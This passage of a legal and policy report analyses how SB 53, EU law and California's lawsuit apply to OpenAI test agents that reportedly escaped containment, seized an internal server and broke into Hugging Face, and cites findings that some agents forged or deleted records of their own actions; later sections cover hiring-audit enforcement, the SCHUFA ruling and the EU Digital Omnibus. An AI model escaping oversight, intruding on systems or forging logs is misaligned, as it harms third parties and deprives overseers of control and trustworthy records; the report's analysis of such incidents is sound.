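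SB 53 avoids most of the argument about scope, which Pistillo spends a chapter on, because its requirements don't depend on whether a model is on the market. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, and to plan for a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than these planning duties. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same applies when someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, but the breach fell far short of that threshold. Because the breach caused no death or injury, it does not count as a loss of control under the law's reporting rules, even though it is the clearest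 one a developer has yet reported.

METR's findings fit much of the remaining part, the rule on models that deceive their developers. Agents researched how to forge or delete the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small-scale forgeries. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception would not apply, because this test was designed to provoke hacking, not forgery.

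OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company's monitoring, and that the deception revealed no greater risk of catastrophe. The second answer would be awkward because OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. If the clause applies, the 15 days run from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the deception on the day it traced the breach, it would have had to report by 4 August.

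Data protection and computer crime laws apply to research as well as products. Recital 25 of the AI Act (online AI Act Explorer) requires research and development to comply with other EU law, and Article 2(7) leaves data protection law intact. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, unauthorised access to personal data is a breach regardless of who gains access. It is unclear whether the private data from Hugging Face was personal, but login credentials linked to identifiable users probably were.

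But the regulation puts the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which was Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have had the same duty if a human hacker had stolen the data. A data protection authority could ask Hugging Face whether its servers were secure enough, but might have no reason to ask OpenAI how it lost control of several hundred agents.

Computer crime law describes the act itself most accurately. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access to a computer system without permission, at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. The agents got past such measures, but criminal law requires a person who intended the act, and no human told them to attack Hugging Face. The directive makes companies liable for crimes committed for their benefit by someone in a leading position, or by a person under their authority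 whom they failed to supervise. An AI agent is not a person, so neither rule fits. The team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May knew that some agents were online, but that falls well short of intending the July break-in.

A civil claim could succeed with less. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, separately from the state's lawsuit, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. A court may have to decide whether a company "knowingly" enters a computer when its software does so and no one at the company knows.

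The laws would also have differed if OpenAI had stopped the agents at the end of June, when they had reached the internet and taken over an internal server but had not yet broken into anyone else's systems. Data protection authorities would have had no stolen data to investigate, and there would have been no victim to bring a lawsuit. The AI Act would not have required a report either. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that other EU laws often define an incident by its potential consequences as well as its actual ones, whereas the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. SB 53 might have required a report, but only if the agents had used deception. Yet a warning would have been most useful at that point, because nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed and the first break-in was more than a week away.

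## What has been enforced, and whether one concern displaces the other

The EU has not yet reached a decision in its inquiries into escaped agents, but some other AI laws have been in force long enough to have an enforcement record. That record helps test a common complaint among digital-rights groups, that attention to future catastrophes comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. The complaint gained force in July 2026, when the EU postponed its rules on hiring software and other high-risk systems but kept those on general-purpose models on schedule.

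### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has regulated bias in hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For each group, the auditor calculates

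impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

A rule of thumb in US discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as grounds for further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would comply, although rejected candidates could still sue under other laws.

A ratio of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. The invented hiring tool discussed earlier mistakenly rejected 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, so it selected 88% of the women and 92% of the men. Its impact ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.96. The tool would pass easily while wrongly rejecting 2,000 more women than men each year.

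About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked how 391 employers were complying. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. These low figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used software the law covers and others may have sent their notices by email.

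Many employers could also have decided that the law did not apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software but only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

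Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that standard, or employers with worse results may have kept them private to save money. One violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Candidates cannot sue under Local Law 144 itself, but a published audit showing a large gap could prompt a much more expensive discrimination case under other laws.

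The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

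Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm advises employers on such audits, so it could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

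That refusal matters because candidates rarely know enough to complain. *Null Compliance* partly blames the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the city could improve enforcement considerably without new legislation.

Local Law 144 therefore does badly on two of the four tests from the beginning of this report, detecting breaches and changing what companies do. Its poor results are weaker evidence against the EU's AI Act, which treats software that ranks applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override it. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must record its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see those reasons. This should help the authorities distinguish exempt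 companies from those that ignore the law, though it won't help much if they don't have time to read the records.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A European court has dealt more firmly with the question of how much a company relies on a score. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

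EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. If SCHUFA's credit score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid this rule, and the lender might be unable to explain a calculation it had not made. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

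The ruling places responsibility on the company that knows how the score works. Whether the rule applies depends on what the lender does in practice, so a bank cannot avoid it just by having an employee sign each rejection. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose software ranks job applicants, if employers nearly always follow the ranking.

The judgment did not ban credit scores or decide whether this one was fair. Data protection law allows automated decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. The Court left it to a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. The ruling also came more than five years after the woman first asked SCHUFA for the information, in 2018. But the Court applied a general law from 2016 to an opaque scoring system without any new AI statute, and its interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

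### California's safety frameworks

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the leading developers have published the safety frameworks it requires. Checking whether these frameworks exist is much easier than checking hiring audits in New York, because only a few companies must publish them and everyone knows which ones.

Checking whether a company has followed its framework is harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high". The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently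 over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can dispute what their promises mean, much as employers in New York can decide that their software is outside the law. California at least requires developers to make the promises public. An outside group read OpenAI's framework, compared it with the company's conduct and made a specific accusation, which a rejected job applicant can seldom do.

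### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of dangerous models and the break-in at Hugging Face. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The two cited laws are general and long predate modern AI.

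The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under constant supervision in secure environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. To prove deception, the state mainly has to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, and does not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

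A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. This theory fits an escaped agent better than a single victim's claim would, because the next target could be almost anyone. But a court would have to accept that a risk created by testing software counts as this kind of interference.

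The state also relies on the number of incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The number of incidents is alarming, though they may differ greatly in seriousness.

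OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the breach. Bonta says the company claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI has said publicly that its own monitoring alerted it.

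The state is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

This would be trivial for OpenAI, but courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, with each of many thousands of communications counted as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how the company confines and monitors its tests could matter more than either sum.

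SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for much of this case because its reporting rules barely fit a break-in that injured nobody. It could still apply indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a practice that breaks another statute as "unlawful". Either way, general laws gave California a way to act against an AI developer without proving that the incident met a catastrophe law's definition.

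States have used similar laws against harm to users. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and collects children's data without proper parental oversight. Neither lawsuit has established that OpenAI broke the law, but together they show that officials can use the same legal tools for both kinds of harm.

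### The Digital Omnibus

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable before most of the high-risk rules had applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to start. The table shows the main dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
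| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The high-risk rules for hiring software are delayed by 16 months. If the rules would have forced the provider to remove the bias from the hypothetical hiring tool, the delay would mean that about 2,700 more qualified women are wrongly rejected. Discrimination law still protects these women, but they have to suspect the software before they can use that law.

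The new dates also leave more systems outside the rules altogether. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards. Frequent updates may eventually bring many tools under the Act, but providers now have a reason to avoid major changes, including some that might reduce bias.

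If a system intended for public authorities is already in use when the rules start, its provider and the authority have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030 to comply. The Dutch tax authorities adopted their risk model fourteen years before the AI Act's duty to assess such systems. For an older system that nobody has redesigned, that gap could therefore be closer to seventeen years.

Another amendment lets companies and public bodies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, if they meet strict conditions. This could help the hiring companies that told the EU's rights agency they lacked such data, though the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A further amendment requires bodies that protect fundamental rights to request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces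 the Act. This adds a step, but the authority must respond without undue delay and obtain any missing documents from the company.

The new ban protects rights more directly. It covers systems built to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The rules on child sexual abuse material are much the same. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause on regulation.

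### Why the high-risk rules were late

At first sight, the timetable and the Code of Practice both suggest that concern about catastrophe has displaced concern about rights. In 2025, developers of advanced models had to assess the risk of losing control of them, while providers of hiring tools can wait until the end of 2027. The Code of Practice also did not make assessing discrimination compulsory.

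In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators also blamed the delay on late technical standards and guidance, and on the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. Starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive, because companies would have had to guess what the authorities would accept.

The rules for general-purpose models did not depend on either of these. The Code of Practice was finished in July 2025, and one office in Brussels supervises the providers, so 27 governments did not each have to appoint a supervisor. This difference explains the timetable, so there is no need to assume that anyone cared less about discrimination.

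Late standards don't fully explain the delay. They may have been late partly because fundamental rights are so hard to turn into technical requirements, as Smuha and Yeung predicted. If so, 16 more months may not be enough. The ban on intimate images also shows that legislators can act without waiting for standards. Its requirement of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is imprecise, yet the ban started to apply about four months after the Omnibus entered into force. The ban was easier to agree on because almost nobody defends the practice, whereas many businesses want to use hiring software.

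Pressure from business may also have contributed to the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Their request therefore does not explain why only the high-risk rules were delayed, but it suggests that the main opposition to those rules came from people concerned about costs and competitiveness rather than catastrophe.

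Colorado had already followed a similar course. Its legislature passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In 2025 it postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, after businesses complained about the burden and legislators failed to agree on changes. The law contained no rules on catastrophic risk that could have drawn attention away from discrimination.

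### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

The claim that one concern displaces the other became prominent in 2023. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair answer about what people should do, but it doesn't show what they do when time and money are short.

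*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that anyone who blames talk of extinction for neglect of present harms has to show that the neglect exists, that the talk caused it, and that the supposed cause draws effort away. Investment in AI, for example, grew at the same time as warnings about extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. It attracted investors and also made people worry about where the technology was heading.

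According to the same analysis, some talk of catastrophe could still distract people, especially if it is abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down current harm. Technology executives who warn of distant dangers while opposing regulation could have that effect. This accusation is narrower than the usual one and easier to check, because one can compare a particular executive's statements with the laws that executive opposes.

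Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such messages distract the public. In 2025 they published three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm to society today, or as beneficial, and then answered questions about different risks.

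Reading headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to individuals. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim. The sample was large, and random assignment means the headlines probably caused the differences between groups. But reading a few headlines is not like following the news for several years, and an opinion given straight afterwards may not last. The experiments also cannot show whether other messages, such as ones that mock concern about bias, would have a different effect.

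A larger problem is that survey respondents can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on biological weapons cannot spend the same morning on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The experimental results and this argument could both be right, since officials may neglect a problem that the public still cares about.

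### How agencies divide their effort

A fall in the share of an agency's staff working on a problem is easy to mistake for displacement. Suppose an agency has 100 staff, of whom 60 work on discrimination. If the government funds 40 more people to examine frontier models, the share working on discrimination falls from 60% to about 43%, although the number is still 60. If the government instead transfers 40 people from the discrimination team, only 20 remain. The transfer takes resources from present victims, but the new hiring does so only if its funding would otherwise have gone to them.

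New York City's record suggests that regulators can neglect rights-based rules even when catastrophic risk is not competing for their attention. The department that enforces Local Law 144 protects consumers and workers and does not examine frontier models, yet it said it lacked the resources to look for violations, and callers could not reach it. The Dutch authorities were also slow to act on the benefits scandal, years before politicians began to discuss extinction from AI.

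The EU has so far limited direct competition between the two concerns by dividing the work. National authorities are to enforce most of the high-risk rules, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A government that has not created its national authority cannot plausibly attribute this to the AI Office's hiring of experts on loss of control, except perhaps where both want the same few specialists.

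The Omnibus makes the division less clear. With some exceptions, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Once the high-risk rules apply, if OpenAI sold a hiring assistant built on one of its own models, the office that is questioning the company about escaped agents would normally also have to check the assistant for bias. The office already has to enforce the new ban on intimate images against the companies it supervises.

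For this work, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to an AI system. It can make a company's promises legally binding and fine the company if it breaks them. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to cooperate. When a national authority asks the Office to act, it has four months to say whether it will.

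It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that included administrators, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so it is unclear how many could investigate a frontier model or a biased hiring tool. In the Omnibus, the European Union says that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources", including enough permanent technical experts. This statement guarantees no particular number of posts, because it is in the preamble and does not affect the EU's budget process.

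Displacement could most plausibly happen in how the AI Office assigns its staff. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic are urgent, technically difficult and widely reported, and the same managers may have to decide how many people to keep on them when complaints about biased systems start to arrive. Conversely, thousands of routine complaints could take up the time of staff who should be examining how developers contain their agents. To find out whether either is happening, the European Parliament could ask the AI Office each year how many staff worked on each kind of harm, how many cases they opened and which ones they postponed for lack of staff.
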